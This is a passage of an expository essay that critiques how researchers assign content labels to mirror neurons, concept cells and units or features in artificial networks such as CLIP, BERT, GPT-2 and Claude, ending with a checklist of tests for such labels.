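The biggest weakness of the experiment is that each object was always paired with the same grip. Activity that separates the ring from the cube could reflect the object, the grip, the path of the fingers, or the immediate goal of grasping that particular object. The observing monkeys' activity did not distinguish the four cases while the object was merely in view, which counts somewhat against the first explanation, but a monkey may attend more to an object once a hand is approaching it. Separating these possibilities would require showing the monkey the same sphere being taken with different grips.

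The researchers also recorded the kinematics and the neurons in separate sessions, so their regressions relate average movements to average activity. The regressions cannot show that the cells responded differently on a trial in which the thumb was higher. The trial-by-trial evidence covers one simple variable, the duration of the movement, which correlated with firing in 189 of the 240 mirror neurons during observation. Because the researchers recorded the cells on different days and combined the recordings afterwards, they could not see how the cells varied together on a single trial.

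### Why kinematics does not exclude goals

A population can carry several kinds of information at once. Suppose one cell fires at s + g and another at s − g, where s is higher for faster reaches, and g is 2 if the person is going to eat the food and −2 if he is going to put it in a container. Half the sum of the two rates is s, and half the difference is g. An experimenter who varied only the speed would find that both cells respond to speed, but would miss that together they also carry information about the purpose.

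Every trial in Chatzimichail and colleagues' study consisted of grasping an object, holding it and letting go, so the purpose of the grasp did not vary. They cite an earlier experiment in which 70.9% of neurons in the ventral premotor cortex were selective for grip and only 12.8% encoded the goal alone. Grip therefore seems to be the more common signal, but that experiment is also evidence that some cells distinguish goals.

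Kinematics can also be a clue to a goal, since people often reach differently for food they mean to eat. But cells that track the reach's kinematics would respond the same way to anyone who reached like that for another reason.

The headline of Dolan's (2026) news report on this study, *Scientists just settled a decades-old debate about the brain's mirror neurons*, goes well beyond these results. Vassilis Raos, a co-author of the study, tells Dolan that sensitivity to kinematics "does not contradict the idea that mirror neurons encode action goals", and that the study does not establish what causal role the cells play in understanding others. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a population of premotor cells carries information about how an observed grasp unfolds, or about something correlated with it in this experiment.

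### Recordings from two people

Human recordings are rare because they require electrodes in the brain. *Hierarchical and context-dependent encoding of actions* (Bougou, Gamez and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from two people, JJ and RD, who are paralysed in all four limbs. Their electrodes were in the motor cortex and the superior parietal lobule, a region near the top of the brain. On each trial, the participant either intended or just watched a hand action, which was lifting, sliding or rotating with either hand. "Intending" meant trying to make the movement oneself, so the experiment did not test whether participants recognised other people's intentions.

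About the same proportion of recorded units responded during intention in both regions, 45.3% in the motor cortex and 46.0% in the parietal region. (Some of these units were small groups of neurons that the electrodes could not separate.) During observation, the figures were 11.4% and 26.2%. Cross-decoding of the three actions, with chance at about 33%, gave these best results:

| Region | Trained on intention, tested on observation | Trained on observation, tested on intention |
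|---|---|---|
| Superior parietal lobule | 81.9% | 93.0% |
| Motor cortex | 48.6% | 63.9% |

In the motor cortex, classifiers trained on observation did better when tested on intention than when tested on observation, where they reached only 54.9%. Bougou and colleagues infer that observation produces a version of the intention code there that is too weak to show up in most single units. A classifier can learn the direction of this code from many weak examples and then do well when the signal along that direction is stronger.

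In the main task, however, the participants also saw a video of the action while they were intending it, so a purely visual code would also have produced successful cross-decoding. JJ repeated the task in three sessions with only a still picture of a hand during intention, and parietal cross-decoding still worked in both directions, though less well. This result makes a purely visual explanation unlikely, but it comes from only one person.

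In a further experiment, RD alone received an instruction to make one movement and then saw a video that could show a different one. The information carried by the parietal region depended on his task. The table gives the best decoding accuracy for that region. Chance was 25% because the classifier had to identify both the hand and one of two actions.

| Task | Instructed action | Action in the video |
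|---|---|---|
| Intend the movement, ignore the video | 91.9% | at chance |
| Watch the video, ignore the instruction | near chance | 66.3% |
| Intend the movement, then answer a question about the video | 97.5% | 52.9% |

RD watched the same kind of video in all three tasks. If seeing an action automatically triggered a matching motor code, neural activity should have reflected the video in the first task too. Decoding from a limited sample of cells could miss a weak signal, but the change between tasks is large. In the motor cortex, decoding of the video's action was poor or at chance in all three tasks.

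Bougou and colleagues interpret the parietal code as representing the action as a concept that is not tied to a particular movement. RD and JJ may instead have silently named the actions. Earlier work that Bougou and colleagues cite found a shared code for action verbs and observed actions in the human posterior parietal cortex. If the participants thought of the word "rotate" both when they intended a rotation and when they saw one, cross-decoding would succeed even if the neurons did not mirror the movement. Neither participant could move their hands, so the results may also differ in people who can carry out the actions they see.

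### Codes that the brain may not use

All these studies used classifiers or other statistical methods to find a code, and the brain may have nothing that reads the activity in the same way. Chatzimichail and colleagues note that engineers have successfully calibrated brain-machine interfaces, which control devices such as prosthetic arms from neural signals, with activity recorded while animals or patients only watched movements. This shows that a computer can use the activity, but leaves open whether the brain does.

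To show that the monkey's brain uses a population code, an experimenter would have to change the neural activity during observation. For example, the experimenter could shift the activity from the pattern for a pinch towards the pattern for a grab while the monkey watches a pinch, and see whether the monkey then acts as though it had seen a grab. Zhao and Schieber think that even selectively silencing mirror neurons during observation is beyond current techniques. They also suggest that the activity may represent movements the monkey might make in response to what it sees. If the monkey prepared a different response to each of four observed grasps, an experimenter could decode which grasp it saw even if the activity represented only the responses.

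Some causal evidence concerns F5 more generally. Pomper and colleagues discuss a study in which monkeys with bilateral lesions of the F5 neurons that project to the medial prefrontal cortex became worse at detecting when another individual had made a wrong choice. Hickok had no evidence of this kind in 2009. But the lesions were not limited to mirror neurons, and noticing a wrong choice depends on knowing which choice brings a reward, so it is unclear whether the monkeys had trouble recognising the movement.

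Pomper and colleagues suggest that many F5 mirror neurons follow the pursuit of a goal, such as getting the disc into its final position, from the observer's point of view. The goal could belong to the observing monkey, which gets water once the actor has held the disc in place for a moment, or to the actor. To distinguish these possibilities, they propose varying only the actor's reward, in a way that the monkey can predict. If the goal is the monkey's own, the cells should reflect only the monkey's expected reward, and the monkey should not notice when the actor makes a poor choice. If the goal is the actor's, the cells should reflect the actor's expected reward, and the monkey should notice poor choices. Even the second result wouldn't show that the cells represent what the actor wants, since their content could be a prediction about the world, *the actor is about to get a large reward*.

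## Which lessons carry over to artificial networks

Four inferences that caused problems in mirror neuron research are just as tempting with artificial networks. Researchers name a unit after the stimulus that activates it most, assume that a state keeps its content in a new context, take a correlation as evidence that the system uses the information, and assume that a system that represents a goal is attributing it to someone. These inferences are easier to check in artificial networks, but even complete access to a system does not guarantee correct conclusions about it.

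### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502, which was the processor in several early home computers. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, while it started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

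Jonas and Kording treated each switch of a transistor from off to on as a "spike" and compared its spike rate with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, and neuroscientists might have called neurons with the same tuning "brightness cells". Yet none of the five transistors they present as examples is directly related to the pixel's brightness. The tuning probably arose because both the brightness and the chip's activity varied between stages of a game.

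Jonas and Kording also removed the transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two of the games. These transistors belong to simple circuits, such as those that add two numbers, and would do the same job in any program that needed it. So even if Donkey Kong will not start without a particular transistor, that does not justify calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor". This is a warning for AI researchers, who often rely on interventions to correct mistaken conclusions drawn from correlations.

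Looking at the whole population helped only a little. Jonas and Kording reduced the chip's activity to six main patterns and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some patterns closely followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. The population therefore carried information about variables that matter to the chip's operation, but finding this did not explain how the chip computes.

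Jonas and Kording accept that a brain differs from a processor in many ways. For example, neurons are of many types and partly random, while the chip has one type of transistor and is fully predictable. Another difference makes the test less fair to neuroscience. The processor can run any program, and it runs Donkey Kong because of instructions in memory, so no one should expect a transistor to specialise in that game. Much of what a brain or a trained network can do depends on its connections, so specialised parts are more likely. The experiment shows how little tuning and lesions can prove, but not that specialised units are rare.

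The choice of which parts to label also matters. Electrical engineers find it more useful to think of the 6502 in terms of adders and registers (small stores that hold one number each) than in terms of single transistors. Williams and colleagues argue that a neural network need not have one correct division into parts, because different divisions can suit different purposes. So if a label fails for single units, it may still fit a group of them.

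### One set of directions for belief and reality

A language model resembles the chip in that its weights stay the same whatever text it receives, so a state found with one kind of text may have a more general function than that text suggests. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), for example, models read texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and then completed a sentence about either what Anna thinks or the cup's actual colour.

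Earlier researchers had decoded a character's beliefs from a model's activations and changed its answers by altering those activations. Steele and colleagues searched for a small set of directions that would control the answer. Suppose the model has read that Anna believes the cup is blue. The experimenters record the activation along these directions while the model reads another text, in which the colour is red, and copy it into the model's activations for the first text. The model then answers that Anna thinks the cup is red.

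These directions seem to hold a colour without marking it as a belief or a fact. When Steele and colleagues used them on questions about the real colour, the swap had 89–95% of its usual effect. The label *the colour that Anna believes the cup to be* therefore seems too specific. Other directions, active where the model processes the question, determine which of the two colours it gives. Swapping these could change the answer from Anna's colour to the real one without bringing in the colour from the other text. The results were similar in Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2.

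A researcher who had asked only about Anna's beliefs would have intervened successfully but mislabeled the first set of directions. In the language model, these directions supply only *blue*, and something else has to connect it with Anna. The mistake is like assuming that a mirror neuron represents *the experimenter is grasping* because it fires when he grasps.

A search for directions that change the answer may find some that the model does not normally use. To guard against this, Steele and colleagues tested the directions on new examples, compared them with random ones, and checked that removing the question directions disrupted the model's ordinary processing. But they used very short texts, mostly about colours, and did not test whether the models could predict what Anna would do. They take no position on whether any of the states they found is a belief.

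A label may also fail when the prompt's wording changes. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which models' representations of the actual situation stayed fairly stable when the prompt changed, but their representations of other people's beliefs were sensitive even to changes that should not have mattered.

### A network fitted to monkey neurons

Nobody can yet silence just the mirror neurons in a monkey's brain, because they are scattered among other cells in several areas. In *Selective perturbation of mirror and non-mirror neurons in an in silico model*, Guglielmi, Albertini and colleagues (2026) instead built an artificial network with one unit for each of 355 neurons from earlier recordings. Of these, 106 were in F5, 163 in F6 (another motor area) and 86 in AIP, part of the parietal lobe. In some of the recorded trials, a tone signalled whether the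 monkey should grasp one of three objects or stay still. In others, the monkey watched an experimenter do the same task.

The network is *recurrent*, which means that its units influence one another over time. The state xᵢ of unit i changes according to

τᵢ dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼrⱼ + Iᵢ

Here rⱼ is the firing rate of unit j, wᵢⱼ is the strength of its connection to unit i, Iᵢ is the input to unit i from outside the network, and τᵢ determines how quickly unit i responds. Training adjusted the connections until each unit's firing rate closely followed that of its neuron. Guglielmi and colleagues trained 20 networks from different random starting points, and the average correlation with the recordings was 0.94.

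They then silenced units by setting their firing rates to zero, and measured how well classifiers could still identify what was happening in the task. In AIP, silencing excitatory mirror units impaired classification of whether the experimenter was grasping or staying still more than silencing excitatory non-mirror units did. In F5 and F6, silencing excitatory non-mirror units impaired classification of the monkey's own actions more than silencing excitatory mirror units did. Distinguishing the monkey's grasps from the experimenter's depended mainly on inhibitory units in F5 and F6, both mirror and non-mirror.

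The network produces no movements or choices, so silencing a unit cannot affect behaviour. It can only lower the accuracy of the classifier, which is not part of the network. A drop in accuracy therefore does not show that monkeys use mirror neurons in AIP to recognise what others are doing. Guglielmi and colleagues accordingly treat the classifier's accuracy as an "operational readout" of how strongly the population represents the information.

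Even the loss of information may be smaller than the drop in accuracy suggests. Suppose a classifier learns that the total activity of some units is 6 when the experimenter grasps and 2 when he stays still, and sets its threshold at 4. Silencing a few inhibitory units then raises both totals by 3, to 9 and 5. The classifier now labels every trial a grasp, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. But the totals are still 4 apart, and a new classifier with a threshold of 7 would make no mistakes. Guglielmi and colleagues used classifiers trained before the silencing. Training new ones afterwards would help to distinguish lost information from information that has changed format.

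The network's inputs are another problem. They indicate which object is present and whether the tone meant "grasp" or "stay still", but they don't represent the experimenter's moving hand. Any difference between the two kinds of observation trial must therefore come from the tone. If the experimenter grasped the object after the wrong tone, a real mirror neuron might respond to his hand, but the corresponding unit could not. The network also has separate input weights for execution and observation, so its design introduces some of the difference between self and other. However, Guglielmi and colleagues found that some of that difference remained when they turned the inputs off.

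A unit that copies a neuron's firing does not necessarily have the same content. On a theory like Dretske's or Millikan's, the neuron's content depends on what its activity did for the animal. Training rewarded the unit only for matching a firing rate, and no later process in the network uses its output to grasp an object. The model is more useful as a source of predictions. One is that disrupting inhibitory neurons in F6 should blur the distinction between a monkey's own actions and those of others.

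### Frog and Toad

Other researchers have looked for mirror-like units in networks that were not fitted to brain recordings. In *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) trained small networks to choose moves for Frog in a simple game with two characters, Frog and Toad. Frog can hop, jump for flies, leap over rough ground or give energy to Toad. A character that runs out of energy is "in distress" and cannot move, which holds up both players. The networks learned from about six million game positions, each labelled with a good move by a rule Wyrick wrote.

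Wyrick's score for a mirror-like unit n is

MNSₙ = min(Δfrogₙ, Δtoadₙ)

where each Δ is the increase in the unit's average activation when that character is in distress. Taking the smaller increase ensures that a unit gets a high score only if it responds to both. In one network with two hidden layers of 17 units each, four first-layer units stood out. One of them had an average activation of 0.003 when neither character was in distress, about 0.05 when Frog was, 0.04 when Toad was, and 0.13 when both were.

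Wyrick interprets such units as sharing a representation between self and other, and finds a basis for something like empathy in the network's connections. But the way the game encodes distress allows a much simpler explanation. A hopping Frog appears in the input as 4 and a hopping Toad as 5, while either character in distress appears as 9. A hypothetical unit that adds the two characters' numbers, subtracts 11, replaces a negative result with zero and multiplies by 0.018 would output zero when both are hopping and a positive number when either is in distress.

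| Who is in distress? | Numbers in the input | Invented unit | Wyrick's unit (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 and 5 | 0 | 0.003 |
| Frog | 9 and 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Toad | 4 and 9 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Both | 9 and 9 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The values 11 and 0.018 were picked to fit these averages, so the close match is not evidence that Wyrick's unit works this way. It does show that a unit could produce this pattern just by responding to large numbers. A good test would be to train new networks in which Frog's distress is a 9 and Toad's is a 1, and see whether shared units still develop. Calculating the score for untrained networks would also help, since some units with random connections will respond to large numbers too.

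Even if the shared units passed these tests and did represent distress, they would differ from mirror neurons because Wyrick's network has no equivalent of watching without acting. It receives a description of both characters and chooses a move for Frog in every case. The content of a shared unit could be *a player is stuck*, which applies equally to Frog and Toad. Wyrick acknowledges that the network has no awareness of itself as an agent, but argues that it must distinguish the two characters' states to choose good moves. That may be true, but a unit that responds alike to both does not make that distinction.

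The connections from these units also only weakly support the comparison with empathy. The four shared units connect strongly to a second-layer unit that favours leaping, which helps Frog escape rough ground. One route to the *help* move runs entirely through units that respond mainly to Toad's distress, and another combines these with some of the shared units. Wyrick calls the second route empathy-influenced, but traced it from connection strengths and did not switch off the shared units to see whether Frog helped less often. Helping also needs no special motive, since the training rule rewarded it and the game cannot advance while Toad is stuck.

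The average score across units rose early in training and then declined as the network got better at the game. Wyrick takes this to mean that mirror-like patterns are richest when the network needs the most flexibility. It could also mean that the network first responds to both characters' distress in the same way and gradually learns to tell them apart.

Some AI safety researchers want to increase this kind of sharing. One approach is to train language-model agents to represent themselves and others more similarly. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) objects that the method depends on correctly identifying which activations represent the self and which represent others. If those labels are wrong, training could make two activation patterns more alike without making the system more considerate. Even with correct labels, identical patterns would not indicate who needs help.

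### What better access can and cannot settle

Many questions about mirror neurons remain open because the experiments that would answer them are difficult or impossible. No one can change a monkey's neural activity from the pattern for an observed pinch to the pattern for a grab, but Steele and colleagues made a very similar change inside a language model when they replaced *blue* with *red*. Changing the numbers for distress in Wyrick's game would need only a new training run. Researchers can train the same network many times, as Guglielmi and colleagues did, to check whether a result depends on the random starting point.

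It is harder to tell what activity in an artificial network is about. A neuron that helps to close a monkey's hand around a raisin has effects on a real raisin, which limits what its activity could plausibly be about. A language model that processes a story about Anna's cup has no contact with any cup. The sentence "In reality the cup is red" is just more text, so the directions that select the real colour might represent only *what the text presents as fact*. The model's states could still have content, since people can think about places they know only from books. But because an invented story has no actual cup to check, no experiment with such stories can separate *what is real* from *what the text presents as real*.

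Artificial networks have no evolutionary history, but this matters less if training can provide functions instead. A researcher then has to ask what training rewarded. Wyrick's network had to match a rule for choosing moves. Doing so might require detecting that a character was stuck, but it did not require representing suffering.

### Tests for a content label

The tests below apply to any label for a unit, a direction or a population of neurons, although many are not yet practical in brains. They cannot rule out every alternative content, because someone can always think of another.

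1. Find cases that fit the label but not its most plausible rivals, such as a missed reach if the label is a motor goal, and cases that fit the rivals but not the label.
2. Use new examples that played no part in choosing the state, including different wordings or images with the same meaning.
3. Repeat the search with shuffled labels and, for an artificial network, before training. If it finds equally good candidates, the label may describe the search method or the inputs better than anything the network has learned.
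4. Test the state in other contexts. If a supposed belief direction also controls answers about reality, the label is too narrow.
5. Change the state and see whether the system's behaviour changes in the way the label predicts, without similar changes in unrelated behaviour. Then remove the state during normal operation to check that the system relies on it.
6. Look for misfires that mislead the system, and check that correcting the state corrects the behaviour.
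7. If the label mentions someone's goal or belief, keep the goal or belief the same but change whose it is. If the state stays the same, it does not represent who has it.

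## Reading single units in artificial networks

The simplest content label applies to a single unit, such as "the cat unit". The best evidence that a single unit can deserve such a label comes from the human brain, where some cells respond to almost any picture of one particular person, and a few also respond to that person's written name.

### Cells that respond to one person

*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) describes recordings from eight people with epilepsy. Doctors had placed electrodes in each patient's medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, to find where the seizures began. In the first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. In a later session, the researchers showed several different pictures of whatever had made a unit respond.

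Of the 993 units they recorded, many of which were small groups of neurons, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of these responded to different pictures of the same person or thing. One cell fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, and hardly at all for the other 80 pictures the patient saw. A cell in another patient fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and the words "Halle Berry". It did not fire for other people dressed as Catwoman. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a cell from a later study that fired for pictures of Oprah Winfrey and for her name, whether written or spoken. A name looks nothing like a face, so visual similarity cannot explain why the Berry and Winfrey cells responded to both.

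One recording includes a plausible case of misrepresentation. A small group of neurons responded to photographs of the Sydney Opera House, to the words "Sydney Opera", and to photographs of the Baha'i Temple, which the patient mistook for the Sydney Opera House. If the content of the firing was *the Sydney Opera House*, it misrepresented the temple in the same way the patient did, which is the kind of evidence the error condition requires. But nobody changed the neurons' activity to see whether the patient's answer depended on it.

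### How many things one cell responds to

Neuroscientists often call these cells *concept cells*. Quian Quiroga and colleagues rejected the idea that they are *grandmother cells*, hypothetical neurons that each respond to just one person or thing, such as your grandmother. Some of their units responded to two different people, and if each cell responded to only one thing, the researchers would have been very lucky to find the right picture in half an hour. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, who appeared with Aniston in the television series *Friends*. The cell's content might therefore have had more to do with the series than with Aniston.

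Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), used recordings of 1,425 units in 11 patients to estimate how selective such cells are. Their best estimate was that a cell responds to about 0.54% of the things a person can recognise. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 things, each cell responds to 50 to 150 of them. If the medial temporal lobes contain about a billion neurons, each thing activates about five million of them.

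A cell like this can easily look like a grandmother cell. Suppose it responds to 0.54% of things and the patient sees pictures of 88 different things. The probability that it responds to none of them is 0.9946⁸⁸, or about 62%. It has a 30% chance of responding to exactly one and an 8% chance of responding to more. So nearly four in five of the cells that respond at all would seem to respond to only one thing, although each responds to about a hundred.

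The estimate is rough because electrodes miss neurons that stay silent and the patients mostly saw familiar subjects, so the true percentage could be lower. Waydo and colleagues also acknowledge that the cells might signal how familiar a thing is or how recently the patient saw it. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* offers another explanation, in which a cell responds to anything within a certain region of a space of visual features. This could explain why one cell responds to two similar-looking people, but a written name would have to activate the cell by some other route, such as memory.

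### Units for people and topics in CLIP

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported similar units in CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions. One unit responds to spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and images of the word "spider". The team sampled 50 units from a late layer and judged 76% of them interpretable. Another 18% were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated features, and the team could not interpret the remaining 6%.

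Most of these judgements relied on the images and words that activated a unit most, but Goh and colleagues used about 650 images to examine one unit over its whole range of activation. At the highest activations, more than 90% of the images were related to Donald Trump. At lower ones, the unit also responded to people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence. CLIP recognises far more people than it has dedicated units for, and Goh and colleagues think that the Trump unit helps to represent Pence, so these weaker responses should not be dismissed as errors. CLIP can also often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but OpenAI's researchers reported finding no unit for the city.

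Another unit responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Adding that string to a picture of a dog can make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. CLIP's classification is wrong, but the unit's response may not be. If the unit's content is *piggy bank*, it misrepresented the picture. If its content is *something to do with money*, it correctly represented the dollar signs, and the mistake arose later in the network. Goh and colleagues favour interpretations of the second kind. They think of these units as tracking topics and warn that the term "concept neurons" may lead people to read too much into them. CLIP's happiness unit, for example, responds to smiles and to words like "joy", whether or not anyone in the picture is happy.

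### Three features in two units

CLIP's units are unusually easy to label. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that units with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models. One possible explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has units by representing them along overlapping directions.

Suppose a network has only two units to keep track of three features, *cat*, *violin* and *Tuesday*. It can give each feature a direction at 120 degrees to the other two:

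cat = (1, 0)  violin = (−0.5, 0.87)  Tuesday = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation pattern is the sum of the directions for the features that are present. The readings in the table measure that pattern along each feature's direction.

| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cat reading | Violin reading | Tuesday reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Violin | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
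| Tuesday | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Cat and violin | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A cat activates unit 1 most, but the unit's value also changes when a violin or a Tuesday is present, and it falls to 0.5 when a cat appears with a violin. Someone who looked only at what activates the unit most would call it a cat unit. Unit 2 does not respond to a cat, whether or not a violin is present.

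The directions work better. A cat on its own gives the correct cat reading of 1, but also readings of −0.5 for the two absent features. These unwanted readings are called *interference*, and a threshold at zero removes them, leaving 1, 0 and 0. The general form, as the Transformer Circuits Thread (a website for Anthropic's interpretability research) gives it, is

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists how strongly each feature is present, the columns of W are the feature directions, h is the activation pattern, and x′ lists the final readings. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b, which is zero in this example, moves the threshold.

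The threshold doesn't help when features occur together. With a cat and a violin, both readings fall to 0.5, and with all three features the pattern is the same as with none. The code therefore suits *sparse* features, meaning ones that are usually absent. If each of the three is independently present in 5% of inputs, two or more occur together in only 0.7% of inputs. If each is present in half of inputs, two or more occur together half the time.

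Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn such arrangements by themselves. They trained networks to store five features of differing importance in two units. When the features were common, the networks stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four, and at 90% they stored all five, with the features' directions forming a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature also produces a reading of 0.31 for each of its neighbours. A threshold at zero would not remove these extra readings. Setting b to −0.31 would, but it would also reduce the correct reading from 1 to 0.69.

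Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how much of this holds for large networks. Units can also be polysemantic without superposition. If two units represented two features along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), both units would respond to both features, even though there were enough units for each feature to have its own. Where superposition occurs, it probably affects some features more than others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that rare features are the natural candidates, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions.

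### A unit whose meaning changed with the dataset

A unit can seem to have one clear meaning just because a researcher tested it on one kind of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied the 768 units in the last layer of the language model BERT. For a sample of these units, they looked at the ten sentences that activated each unit most in each of four collections of text.

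With questions from the website Quora, unit 221 seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs. With passages from Wikipedia, the sentences that activated it most began with dates and described historical events. With sentences from novels, characters took things out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase. This was not unusual, since the units examined averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

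Two annotators, working independently, both found a pattern in 80% of the lists for single units, compared with only 14% of lists of ten random sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the lists for random directions, so the patterns were not evidence that BERT's units had special meanings.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the way BERT groups similar sentences together. The sentences furthest along almost any direction in BERT often come from one cluster, and different collections of sentences have different clusters. Similarly, the ten most northerly people in one country may all live in the same fishing village, while those in another might be miners, but that doesn't mean north has anything to do with fishing or mining.

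Some of BERT's directions do have a more general meaning. For certain units, particular words became steadily more or less common as activation increased, in all four collections. But lists of top sentences are a poor way to find such relationships, because a sentence usually involves several concepts and the sentences with the most extreme activations are often odd. The most unusual 1% of the Quora questions filled 48% of the places on the units' top-ten lists.

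One way to reduce the risk is to choose units by their effect on the model's output. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied units that each promote a particular next token, and argued that these units should behave more consistently across contexts. The texts that activated them most came from at least two types of source. The paper accepts that the illusion could still occur if a unit's highest activations all came from one kind of text.

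### Descriptions written by another model

Large networks have too many units for people to examine by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 units of the kind they were studying in GPT-2 XL. Given pieces of text with a unit's activation at each token, GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the unit seemed to respond to. It then used the description to predict the unit's activations on other text. The description's score measured how well these predictions matched the real activations. Just over 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or more, where 1 is a perfect match, but most scored poorly.

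Jing Huang and colleagues tested the highest-confidence descriptions in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They treated each description as a claim that the unit responds to everything that fits the description and to nothing else. Suppose a unit described as responding to "days of the week" responds to "Monday", "Friday" and "payday". Two of those three words fit the description, but the unit misses the other five days. Huang and colleagues also changed the units' activations to see whether the model's use of the described concept changed. They found that the descriptions had high error rates and that changing the activations had little or no effect on the model's use of the concept.

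A unit may contribute to the model's computation even if changing it has little effect, because the model may spread a concept over many units. A unit that belongs to several overlapping directions may also have no short, accurate description. Better descriptions would not solve that problem, so researchers began to look for something more suitable to describe than single units.

### Replacing units with learned features

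A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train on a model's activation patterns. It rewrites each pattern as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers call these learned directions features, although they still have to find out what, if anything, each one tracks. For an activation pattern x,

f = ReLU(Ex + c)
x̂ = Df + d

The matrix E turns the pattern into a list of feature strengths, f, most of which are zero. The columns of D are the learned directions, x̂ is the reconstructed pattern, and c and d are learned constants. In its standard form, training reduces the average value of

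L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the squared distance between the original pattern and the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, weighted by λ. Each direction has length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the second term just by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

If *cat*, *violin* and *Tuesday* rarely occur together, most of the patterns in the earlier example lie along three directions, and the autoencoder can learn exactly those three. But suppose cats often appear with violins. Their joint pattern, (0.5, 0.87), also has a length of 1. The cat and violin features can reconstruct it perfectly, each with a strength of 1, which adds 2λ to the loss. A fourth feature along (0.5, 0.87) can also reconstruct it perfectly but adds only λ. Training will therefore favour a *cat with violin* feature, and the ordinary cat feature will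 not activate when a violin is present. A researcher who labelled the ordinary feature "cat" would find that it misses some cats for no obvious reason.

In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features, including ones for Rwanda, neuroscience and sadness. Chalmers reports that only around 100 were active at a time. When the researchers amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model kept talking about the bridge. This is better evidence than the descriptions of GPT-2's units, because changing the activity had an effect that fitted the label. But amplification can push a model into states it never normally enters, so it doesn't show how much the model usually relies on the feature.

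Chalmers puts the share of interpretable features at just under half. However, Claude itself interpreted them, and the share depends on which features are counted, since many in the largest set were *dead* (almost never active). The labels were also inexact, since other bridges could activate the Golden Gate feature. Some expected features were missing. Only just over half of London's 32 boroughs seemed to have a feature, although the model could list them all when asked.

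### Are the learned features stable, complete and causal?

Later work has raised doubts about how much the features reflect the model rather than the autoencoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting points. In one comparison, using Llama 3 8B and about 131,000 features, the autoencoders shared only about 30% of their features. The unshared features could still be useful for describing the activations, but other sets of features could be useful too.

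Any method that assigns content labels should also be tested on untrained networks. Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and they report that automated interpretability scores were similar for random and trained networks. Even a random network turns similar texts into similar activation patterns, so the texts that most activate a direction can have a recognisable theme even if the network has learned nothing. A description's high score is therefore weak evidence that training gave the feature that content.

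The features may not be basic units of meaning either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the learned directions. It split a feature for Einstein into *scientist*, *Germany* and *famous person*. They also found that larger autoencoders contained information that smaller ones missed, so a model may have a concept even if one autoencoder finds no feature for it.

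The evidence on causal relevance is more favourable, though still mixed. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers used a related method on Claude 3.5 Haiku while it worked out the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Such a specific change in the model's reasoning is hard to explain if the features had nothing to do with the two states. But *AxBench* (2025), a comparison of ways to control language models, found that sparse autoencoders were not competitive with simpler methods, including prompting. It is therefore easier to show that features have some causal effect than to show that they have a precise one.

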